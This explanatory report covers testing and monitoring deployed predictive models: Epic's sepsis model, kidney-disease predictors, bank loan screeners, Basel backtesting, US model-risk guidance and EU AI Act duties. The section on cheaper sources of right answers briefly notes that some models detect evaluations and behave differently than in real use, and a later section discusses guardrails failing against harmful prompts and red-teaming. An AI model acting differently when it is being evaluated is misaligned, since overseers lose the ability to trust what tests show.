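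Epic replied that the analysis had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It also argued that the threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The threshold also can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. The point about tuning is stronger, but if the model needs tuning at each hospital, a buyer can't rely on the figures from Epic's own tests.

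### Why the developer's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. He explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics.

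The model used antibiotics as an input too. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the model appears to have predicted something the doctor already knew. Researchers call this label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its effect on 77,582 Michigan stays by changing which predictions counted:

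| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

The last AUROC means the model did no better than guessing. Having less data early in a stay could explain part of the drop, but an alert is most useful before the doctor has acted, so hospitals should ask for this figure.

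The model's performance also varied between hospitals and was worse where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) gives an average AUROC of 0.65 across studies, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.70. The heterogeneity index is 99.7%, so almost none of the variation between results was due to chance. The interval therefore describes the average hospital, and a hospital buying the model can't use it to predict the AUROC for its own patients.

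### The second version

Epic began developing a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic also replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees and let each hospital train the model on its own records.

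Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. It beat the old version at every site, where the old AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the sites still differed a good deal:

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score |
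|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count isn't available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. Counting them as missed would reduce Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

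Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. In 198,494 encounters, they counted 5,832 sepsis cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a public-health definition and 2,366 under the US government's definition for hospital quality reporting. The AUROC for the same scores was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.85 under the public-health definition and 0.94 under the quality-reporting definition. These differences are much larger than the sampling error, since the interval around each AUROC was at most about 0.02 wide.

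The calibration error was 0.05 to 0.07, which is high given that only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis under Sepsis-3. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a calibration error of 0.029. Dutta and colleagues describe the calibration as relatively poor and note that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. Some label leakage may also have remained. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

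An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* (2026), that local validation and customisation were consistent with the company's guidance to customers. In August 2025, however, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

The developer or the hospitals could have found each of these problems at an earlier stage:

| Problem | Stage | Check |
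|---|---|---|
| More alerts than staff can handle | Planning | Agree on a maximum number of alerts per true case |
| Unreliable billing codes | Data collection | Have doctors review a sample of patient records |
| Treatment orders that reveal the diagnosis | Building, testing | Count only predictions made before treatment |
| Poor results at a new hospital | Deployment | Run the model silently on local patients |
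| A threshold that doesn't transfer | Deployment | Choose it from local scores and outcomes |
| No usable score in the first hour | Deployment | Include these patients when calculating sensitivity |

Changes after the launch are a matter for monitoring, but none of the problems in the table needed years of use to become visible.

### Eight criteria for the kidney-disease models

The five kidney-disease models were trained on data from 279 patients at the Indian hospital, calibrated on another 60 and tested on 61 more. The 97 Boston patients were used for external testing. Eniolade wrote down the eight criteria before analysing the data. A model got two points for each criterion it met, one for coming within 20% of the threshold and none otherwise, so the maximum was 16.

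| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AUROC of at least 0.85 in Boston | All failed |
| Calibration | Error of at most 0.10 in Boston | All failed |
| Stable calibration | Error changes by at most 0.05 between datasets | All failed |
| Coverage | At least 90% in Boston | All failed |
| Stable coverage | Changes by at most 5 percentage points | All failed |
| Interpretability | At least 70% of Boston patients get a single diagnosis | Four passed |
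| Equal treatment of subgroups | Calibration errors differ by less than 0.05 | All failed |
| Transparency | Public code | Automatic pass |

Four models scored 4 points and the fifth scored 2. Fixing the thresholds in advance prevented Eniolade from lowering them after seeing the results, and any hospital could also fix its thresholds in advance. The total score is less useful, because a model gets points for public code however badly it performs. The criteria also ignore sampling error. A model with a measured calibration error of 0.09 on 97 patients would pass, although its true error could easily exceed 0.10. Eniolade suggests accounting for this uncertainty in a later version of the criteria.

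The results show how the models' uncertainty estimates changed between the two hospitals:

| Model | Calibration error, India | Boston | Coverage, India | Boston | Average set size, India | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.022 | 0.761 | 80% | 24% | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.000 | 0.753 | 97% | 21% | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.007 | 0.680 | 97% | 23% | 0.97 | 0.47 |
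| Support vector machine | 0.015 | 0.755 | 92% | 22% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.016 | 0.753 | 98% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Logistic regression missed the 90% target even in India. Chance is a simpler explanation than the model's poor calibration, which Eniolade connects with the miss. The conformal guarantee doesn't require a well-calibrated model, and with 60 patients for calibration and 61 for testing, a predictor that worked as intended would do this badly about 6% of the time. Testing five predictors made at least one such miss more likely.

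#### Why the 90% target failed in Boston

Eniolade chose the probability cut-off for including a diagnosis using the 60 Indian patients, so the guarantee didn't extend to Boston, where the disease was much rarer and some inputs were missing. If a model gave a healthy Boston patient a 95% chance of disease, "healthy" got only 5%, which was below the cut-off, so the set of diagnoses left out the right answer. Calibrating on 6,000 Indian patients would have made the cut-off more precise for India but wouldn't have helped in Boston.

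An average set size below 1 means that some sets were empty because neither diagnosis reached the cut-off. XGBoost, another model made of many decision trees, gave empty sets to 51 of the 97 Boston patients. A hospital could treat an empty set as a reason to call a doctor, so XGBoost gave more warning than the other models. It still got the lowest score because the interpretability criterion favours single diagnoses, right or wrong. Eniolade acknowledges that the share of single diagnoses means little without coverage.

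Recalibrating on Boston patients would restore the coverage guarantee. But if a model can't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, always answering "healthy" covers only 76.3% of Boston patients, so to reach 90% the predictor would have to give both diagnoses to about 58% of them. Those sets would accurately reflect the model's uncertainty but would be of little use to a doctor.

### Definitions of disease and effects on patients

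The kidney study also has a problem with how it defines disease. Kidney disease must last at least three months to count as chronic, but Eniolade identified the Boston cases from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, measured during a single admission. Some of those patients may have had a temporary kidney injury.

The AUROCs near 0.5 are also odd. The formula that defined the Boston cases uses only creatinine, age and sex, so ranking the patients by creatinine alone should have separated the ill from the healthy quite well. All five models had creatinine as an input, but they may have relied on other inputs, or the two datasets may not have matched properly. For example, the Indian records list blood urea, while Eniolade used blood urea nitrogen from the Boston records. Blood urea nitrogen is less than half as large for the same blood sample, and Eniolade doesn't describe a conversion.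 This difference alone probably doesn't explain the results, but a hospital should compare the units of every input before it attributes poor results to the model or its patients.

Neither old records nor a silent test can show whether a model helps patients, because nobody knows what the doctors would have done with its alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with testing a model in use. They count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help produce the sepsis label it seems to have predicted.

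Dutta and colleagues discuss an earlier before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alerts based on the Epic model began. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would have fallen even if the alerts saved nobody. Randomly choosing which wards get the alerts first, and counting deaths among all patients, would give better evidence.

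### How many local cases a check needs

A small check is enough to detect a very bad model. Suppose a hospital tried one of the kidney predictors on 20 typical patients. If the true coverage were 23%, the hospital would expect about five prediction sets to contain the right diagnosis. If it were 90%, the chance that ten or fewer would contain it would be less than one in 100,000. The hospital could reject the model within days, provided it already knew which patients had the disease.

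Checking a model that might be good enough takes much longer. Suppose a hospital has 15,000 encounters a year, 3% of them with sepsis, which makes 450 cases. It decides to use a sepsis model only if the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity is above 50%, counting only alerts before treatment. If the model catches 60% of the cases in the test, the result depends on how long the hospital waits:

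| Sepsis cases | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 41% to 77% | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 60 | 50.2% to 69% | 12 weeks |
| 370 | 222 | 55% to 65% | 10 months |

With 100 sepsis cases, the model only just passes. A model with a true sensitivity of 60% would pass this test only slightly more than half the time, so the hospital would often reject a model that meets its requirement. With 370 cases, such a model would pass about 97% of the time. Adding patients without sepsis would not make the estimate of sensitivity more precise.

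The hospital also has to look for sepsis among patients without an alert, since reviewing only the alerts doesn't show which cases the model missed. It could apply a computerised definition of sepsis to every patient and have doctors check a random sample, as Dutta and colleagues did with 35 records.

Training a model locally takes far more data than checking it. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters, which would take the hospital in this example almost 17 years to collect. The hospital could share data with similar hospitals instead. It should still use its own patients' data to choose the alert threshold, because thresholds at the four health systems ranged from 14 to 37.

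## Monitoring after deployment: NIST's 2026 report and a banking rule

A hospital that has tested a sepsis model on its own patients still has to check whether the model keeps working. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring a system while people are using it. AI 800-4, NIST's March 2026 survey of the field, lists many problems but sets no limits. By contrast, banking supervisors have since the 1990s set a limit for one narrow kind of model: if a bank's trading-risk model makes more than a fixed number of errors in a year, the bank has to hold more capital.

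### NIST's survey of the field

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops from April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Federal staff, AI developers, companies that deploy AI, outside evaluators and academics took part in the workshops. Two reviewers sorted what people had said and written into six categories of monitoring. The bank with the AI loan screener could find something to measure in each:

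| Category | Question | A measurement for the loan screener |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Default rate on approved loans |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Share of applications that time out |
| Human factors | Do people understand it and get good results? | How often loan officers overrule it, and whether they were right |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Applications with forged payslips that it approved |
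| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Refusals sent without a required explanation |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Access to credit in each district |

Rao and colleagues list the widest range of challenges under human factors, including the burden of collecting feedback from users. The challenges under functionality bear most directly on error rates. Workshop participants wanted performance baselines, and thresholds that would trigger a review when results moved too far from those baselines. They lacked reliable correct answers to compare with a system's outputs, and had trouble detecting drift, a change over time in a system's data or performance. Nobody had settled how often to check, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another said that measuring and recording the uncertainty in monitoring results was "extremely important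 and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

The workshop quotations come from notes, and NIST invited the participants to two of the three workshops. The survey is therefore better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is. NIST says its main contribution is to organise the challenges and report experts' views. AI 800-4 gives a bank questions to ask about its loan screener, but no threshold for how many defaults should cause concern.

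### What a bank can measure, and when

The loan screener's signals arrive at different times:

| Signal | When it arrives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes, jobs and missing fields in applications | At once | Whether people will repay |
| Predicted default probabilities, share of cases referred to staff | At once | Whether the probabilities are still accurate |
| Missed payments | After a month or more | Whether late payers catch up |
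| Defaults | Within a year | Everyone the screener refused |
| Repayment by people it would have refused | Only if the bank lends to some of them | |

Output uncertainty is available at once because the screener calculates it. If more predictions fall near the cut-off between approval and refusal, the bank knows that the screener is separating applications less clearly. But predicted probabilities can be wrong too, as they were for Eniolade's Boston patients.

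Drift detectors usually compare recent inputs with older ones, often using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. To compare applicants' incomes, a bank calculates, for every income level, the share of last year's applicants who earned less and the share of this month's applicants who did. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. With 250 applicants in each group, a gap of about 0.12 would be statistically significant at the 5% level, but with 10,000 in each, about 0.02 would be enough, so a large bank will get alarms about changes too small to matter.

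Even a large change in inputs need not mean more defaults. If $w_g$ is the share of approved loans that go to group $g$ and $d_g$ is that group's default rate, then

$$\text{overall default rate} = \sum_g w_g\, d_g$$

An input detector can register a change in $w_g$ but not in $d_g$. Suppose teachers make up 10% of the bank's borrowers and default at a rate of 2%, while everyone else defaults at 3.7%, so the overall rate is 3.5%. The bank then advertises in schools, and the share of teachers rises to 40%. The detector raises an alarm, although the overall default rate has fallen to 3.0%.

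Now suppose that rents rise sharply. The same kinds of people apply, with the same incomes and jobs, but every group defaults one and a half times as often. This raises the overall default rate from 3.5% to about 5.3%, well above the bank's 4% limit. Rent isn't one of the screener's inputs, so the input detector raises no alert and the screener still predicts 3.5%. The bank first learns of the problem when borrowers miss payments.

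Statisticians call a change in the inputs "covariate shift" and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes "concept drift." The two often happen together, which may partly explain why Lee found so little connection between the strength of a shift signal and the damage.

### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

Once outcomes start to arrive, the bank will want to check them often. Suppose it tests each month's loans with a method that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

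Adding each month's loans to a running total doesn't solve the problem, because an ordinary significance test is valid only if the bank runs it once, on a sample whose size it chose beforehand. If the bank tests the total at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and that chance keeps rising as long as the bank keeps testing.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the default rate is above 4%. Each default multiplies the gambler's money by 0.06/0.04, or 1.5, and each repaid loan multiplies it by 0.94/0.96, or about 0.98. After $n$ loans, with $y_i=1$ for a default and 0 for a repaid loan, the gambler has

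$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{0.06}{0.04}\right)^{y_i}\left(\frac{0.94}{0.96}\right)^{1-y_i}$$

If the true rate is 4%, the bets are fair, and if it is lower, the gambler loses on average. Either way, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The bank can therefore check after every loan and raise an alarm when $W_n$ reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

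Suppose 30 of the first 500 loans default. The gambler then has about $9.70, so there is no alarm yet. A second batch with the same result raises the total to about $93, which gives the bank good evidence that the default rate is above its limit.

The 0.06 in the formula is the default rate that the bank most wants to detect. The test needs about 700 loans on average to raise an alarm if the true rate is 6%, but more than 11,000 if it is 5%. Setting the figure to 0.05 would reduce the 11,000 to roughly 2,500, so the bank should decide beforehand how large a rise it wants to detect.

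A run of good months also makes this test slow to react. After one month with 18 defaults in 500 loans, the gambler has only about six cents left and must recover that loss before reaching $20. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by restoring the money to $1 whenever it falls below that amount. The chart reacts faster to a later rise in defaults, but it will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. The bank would set the chart's alarm threshold based on how many false alarms its staff can investigate each year.

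### The Basel rule for trading models

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international banking standards that countries put into their own rules. Some banks use their own models to estimate how much they could lose on trading. Every day, such a model produces a value-at-risk figure, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. If the figure is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million that day, supervisors count an exception. Comparing the estimates with the results is called backtesting.

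Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the number of exceptions in the past 250 trading days puts the bank's model in one of three zones:

| Exceptions | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

The multiplier helps determine how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses. Leaving aside the other parts of the calculation, if the model produces a figure of €100 million, the bank needs €150 million in the green zone, €170 million after five exceptions, which is in the amber zone (often called yellow), and €200 million in the red zone. In the red zone, the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use the model.

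#### How often the zones are wrong

A sound model with true coverage of 99% produces two or three exceptions a year on average, but sometimes it has bad luck. If the days are independent and the chance of an exception is $p$, the chance of staying green is

$$P(\text{green}) = \sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{250}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{250-k}$$

With $p=0.01$ this is 89.2%, so a sound model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* has the same calculation for worse models, which gives these chances:

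| True coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage has exceptions twice as often as it should, but it stays in the green zone nearly half the time. A lower trigger would catch more of these models but also penalize more sound ones. Raising the trigger to seven exceptions would wrongly reject only 1.4% of sound models but accept 37.5% of models with 97% coverage. The Basel Committee rejected a single threshold because none kept both kinds of error low.

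The amber zone is a way to act on weak evidence. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest coverage of 98%. If daily results followed a bell curve, the bank would have to raise its estimates by about 13% to get back to 99%. Raising the capital multiplier from 1.50 to 1.70 has roughly the same effect, so it approximately corrects the apparent error. The committee made some allowance for extreme losses being more common than a bell curve predicts.

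Frequent checks cause false alarms here too. Over three separate years, a sound model has a 29% chance of leaving the green zone at least once. This is tolerable because leaving the zone leads to a temporarily higher capital requirement and a discussion with the supervisor. Permanently banning a model would require much stronger evidence than five exceptions.

The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Large losses tend to cluster when markets are turbulent, so a model that reacts slowly could produce several exceptions within two weeks. The bank has to document and explain every exception, so the supervisor can check whether they share a cause.

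If the loss or the model's estimate is unavailable for a day, that day counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out data. Individual trading desks have separate limits. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must calculate its capital requirement with the standard formula instead of the bank's model.

### What US supervisors ask of other bank models

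The loan screener isn't a trading model, so the Basel zones don't apply to it. US supervisors cover most other bank models with guidance that contains principles instead of numbers. From 2011 to 2026, the main document was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

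SR 11-7 advises banks to account for uncertainty in their decisions. It notes that they can sometimes quantify it with a confidence interval, and that a range of outputs can help to "avoid spurious precision". It also considers it prudent for a bank to adjust its inputs or calculations to give more adverse results. For the loan screener, whose default rate had an interval from 2.8% to 4.4%, a bank could plan for 4.4%. SR 11-7 comes closer than NIST's framework to settling which end of the interval to use, but it adds that caution does not excuse a failure to improve the model.

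The OCC (2011) described model validation as including ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. *Model Risk Management* (FDIC, 2025), a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation module for bank examiners, covers how often a bank monitors its models, the accuracy thresholds it chooses, and what it must do if performance deteriorates.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, and suggests adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model whose results persistently fall outside the bank's own thresholds. Its sections on model use, validation and monitoring don't mention confidence intervals. Supervisors expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in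 assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

SR 26-2 applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it covers a bank's loan screener that calculates default probabilities but not the bank's chatbot. A footnote describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls, although advice would be most useful to them for these systems.

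Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. However, examiners can use a framework published by the OCC (2026) for evaluating banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in areas such as credit decisions and customer service. The framework has sections on performance monitoring and on extending model risk management. According to The Daily Record (2026), the three agencies also planned to ask banks formally for information on their use of generative and agentic systems.

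### Why fixed triggers are harder for general-purpose AI

A trading model estimates the same quantity every day, and the bank can check each estimate against the next day's accounts. Someone has to read each of the bank chatbot's answers about mortgages, lost cards and foreign transfers to find out whether it was wrong.

Suppose the bank sorts the chatbot's conversations into 50 topics and wants to check 250 answers a year on each. At ten minutes per answer, checking all 12,500 would take about 2,100 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person.

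The bank could then apply the Basel limits to each topic, treating a wrong answer as an exception and allowing an error rate of 1%. Even with a 1% error rate on every topic, the chatbot would leave the green zone on five or six topics in an average year. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the 50 topics below 5%, the bank would have to wait for ten wrong answers on a topic before raising an alarm. A topic with twice the permitted error rate would then trigger an alarm only 3% of the time.

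Frequent updates leave even fewer answers from each version. Rao and colleagues report that organisations struggle to keep up with their suppliers' rapid releases. If a supplier updates the chatbot every month, 250 answers collected over a year come from 12 versions, with about 21 from the current one. A version with a 3% error rate would get all 21 right about half the time, so the bank might see no errors before the next update.

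#### Cheaper sources of right answers

User feedback costs little to collect, but workshop participants warned that the people who answer pop-up surveys are mostly unhappy. Suppose 5% of 10,000 customers get a bad answer, and 20% of those customers respond to the survey, compared with 1% of everyone else. The bank would receive 100 complaints and 95 favourable responses. It might conclude that about half its customers got bad answers, rather than 5%.

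Another option is to have a second AI model check every answer and have people check a random sample. *CENTRY* cites work by Zhang and colleagues that combines synthetic labels, like the AI checker's, with a small number of true ones. The results stay valid however often the operator looks at them. In a simple version, the AI checker might mark 3% of all answers as wrong. People then review 500 random answers, of which the checker had marked 15 as wrong, and find that 20 are. The checker undercounted errors in the sample by one percentage point, so the bank raises its overall estimate from 3% to 4%. The more closely the checker agrees with people, the fewer answers they need to review for the same precision.

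Real conversations are also better evidence than planted test questions. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect an evaluation, and they may then behave differently than in actual use.

A bank can still have fixed triggers if it makes them narrow enough. It could count only answers that misquote an interest rate or fee, since software can check those against the price list. It could also copy the Basel rule on missing data and count every lost conversation record as an error. This count wouldn't cover bad advice about whether to take out a loan, so the bank would need human reviewers for that.

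### Proposals for continual risk estimates and audits

*CENTRY* is a more ambitious attempt to calculate risk while a system runs. It defines risk as expected harm,

$$R = \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,p(\omega)$$

where $p(\omega)$ is the probability of an outcome and $L(\omega)$ is the size of the harm it causes. A 1% chance of losing €1,000 therefore adds €10 to the risk. The method divides the total among the system's datasets, hardware and models, and gives each a risk budget.

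The software predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings. When the actual interactions differ from the prediction, the software estimates which component is the likely cause, updates its estimates, and can then restrict that component's use. It doesn't need a known right answer at every step, which would be a great advantage for a chatbot.

But the method does not measure harm directly. Someone has to decide how bad a wrongful loan refusal is compared with a default, and any error in that judgement carries over into the risk estimate. *CENTRY* also acknowledges that it may not be possible to tell from behaviour alone how much of the risk comes from each component. When rising rents push up defaults, the cause lies outside all three components. A user could add the deployment context as a fourth, but would have to know that it was missing.

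The budget rule compares only total risk with the total budget. With budgets of €20 for data, €10 for hardware and €30 for the model, a system could pass with a model risk of €50 if the data and hardware risks added up to €10. The method has formal guarantees on budgets, false alarms and detection delays, but each depends on stated assumptions, which a bank would have to check against its own system before relying on the guarantees.

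*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating an audit as continual monitoring of whether a system violates a constraint, with an explicit measure of uncertainty. One such constraint is the four-fifths rule from US hiring practice, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

Suppose an AI hiring tool selects 60% of 200 men and 50% of 200 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.83, which is above the 0.80 threshold, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 1.00. With 2,000 people in each group, the interval would run from 0.79 to 0.88 and still extend below the threshold. An auditor who only compared 0.83 with 0.80 would miss how weak the evidence is that the tool passes.

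More data can't resolve a disagreement about what the constraint should be. Vadlamani and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the tool's scores were equally well calibrated across groups. Choosing between these standards is a moral and legal decision. Safety is harder still because there is often no agreed definition to measure against.

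The proposal is a position paper, so it offers a direction for research rather than a tested monitoring system. Its main practical lesson is to define the constraint before collecting the data. The Basel Committee did the same, but its constraint was much easier to define.

### NIST's mathematical argument for continuous monitoring

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical argument that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every possible prompt. Guardrails are the rules, filters and other controls that block harmful requests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) presents the argument, which builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of mathematical rules of a certain strength leaves some true statements unprovable.

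Vassilev's version of the theorem states that for any checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof, there is a true statement it can't verify. The proof uses statements of the form "no program shorter than $n$ can produce this prompt". If the checker could verify such a statement for a large $n$, a program shorter than $n$ could search through all possible proofs, find the prompt and print it, which would contradict the statement.

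But the statements in this proof are about how long a program has to be, not whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, which needs a further argument. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt would let no harmful ones through, although nobody would want to use it. The theorem therefore supports continuous monitoring less strongly than NIST suggests in its announcement.

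The practical case is stronger because people can phrase a harmful request in more ways than any organisation can test, and attackers keep finding new ones. Vassilev recommends that an organisation's own testers, or red team, constantly try to break the guardrails, and that regular updates block what they find. He also recommends preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

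That aim at least gives an organisation something to measure. Suppose a red team spends 300 hours attacking the bank's chatbot without success. If successful attacks occur at random at a constant rate, that rate could be as high as one per 100 hours, at 95% confidence. This figure applies only to the methods the team tried and the version it attacked, so the bank would need a new estimate after an update or when someone publishes a new kind of attack.

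## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding, whereas NIST's framework is voluntary and US supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from their guidance on models. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, whose makers will have to test them, declare their accuracy to buyers and monitor them in use. But it sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require makers to state how uncertain the declared figure is.

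An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device (Annex I), or because its use is on a list (Annex III). The list includes marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and recruiting staff. As Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, points out, this differs from NIST's approach, in which an organisation measures the probability and severity of harm in context. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk in the EU however few mistakes it makes. (The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor tasks, but never those that profile people.)

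Suppose a company in Lyon sells a program that reads job applications, gives each one a score from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants. Employers invite the top 20 to an interview. In the Act's terms, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Most of the duties fall on the provider:

| Article | Stage | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | All | Identify how the ranker could harm applicants, reduce the risks and judge what remains |
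| 10, data | Data collection | Use representative applications, and look for bias and gaps |
| 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | Before release, then kept up to date | Describe the design, tests and results for the authorities |
| 12, logging | Operation | Build the ranker so that it records events automatically |
| 13, instructions for use | Deployment | Tell employers how accurate it is and when it may fail |
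| 14, human oversight | Building, operation | Enable recruiters to understand, overrule and stop it |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Building, testing, operation | Reach an "appropriate" level of each and maintain it |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Operation | Collect and analyse data on its performance |
| 73, serious incidents | Operation | Report them to the authorities |

The company also checks its own compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need assessment by an outside body.

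### The postponed dates

The company doesn't have to meet these requirements yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week before that date. They now apply from **2 December 2027** to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including the ranker, and from **2 August 2028** to those in Annex I products. As reasons for the postponement, the regulation cites delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

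Systems already on the market get more time to comply. If the ranker goes on sale in November 2027, it can stay on sale without meeting the requirements until the company significantly changes its design. Versions intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Retraining the ranker on new applications can alter its accuracy a good deal, but it is less clear whether retraining would count as a change in design.

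The new dates cover only the chapter that contains Articles 9 to 15. The monitoring and reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. In practice, these duties probably start at the same time as those in Articles 9 to 15.

The Digital Omnibus didn't change the wording of Article 9 or of Articles 12 to 15. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a copy of the Act with the changes marked.

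### Acceptable residual risk

Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process throughout the system's lifecycle. The company first identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, the ranker might give lower scores to people with career gaps, which would mostly affect mothers. The company must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone who scores below 50 without reading their applications. It then reduces the risks, preferably by changing the design. Where that isn't feasible, it adds controls. It also gives employers information and, if appropriate, training.

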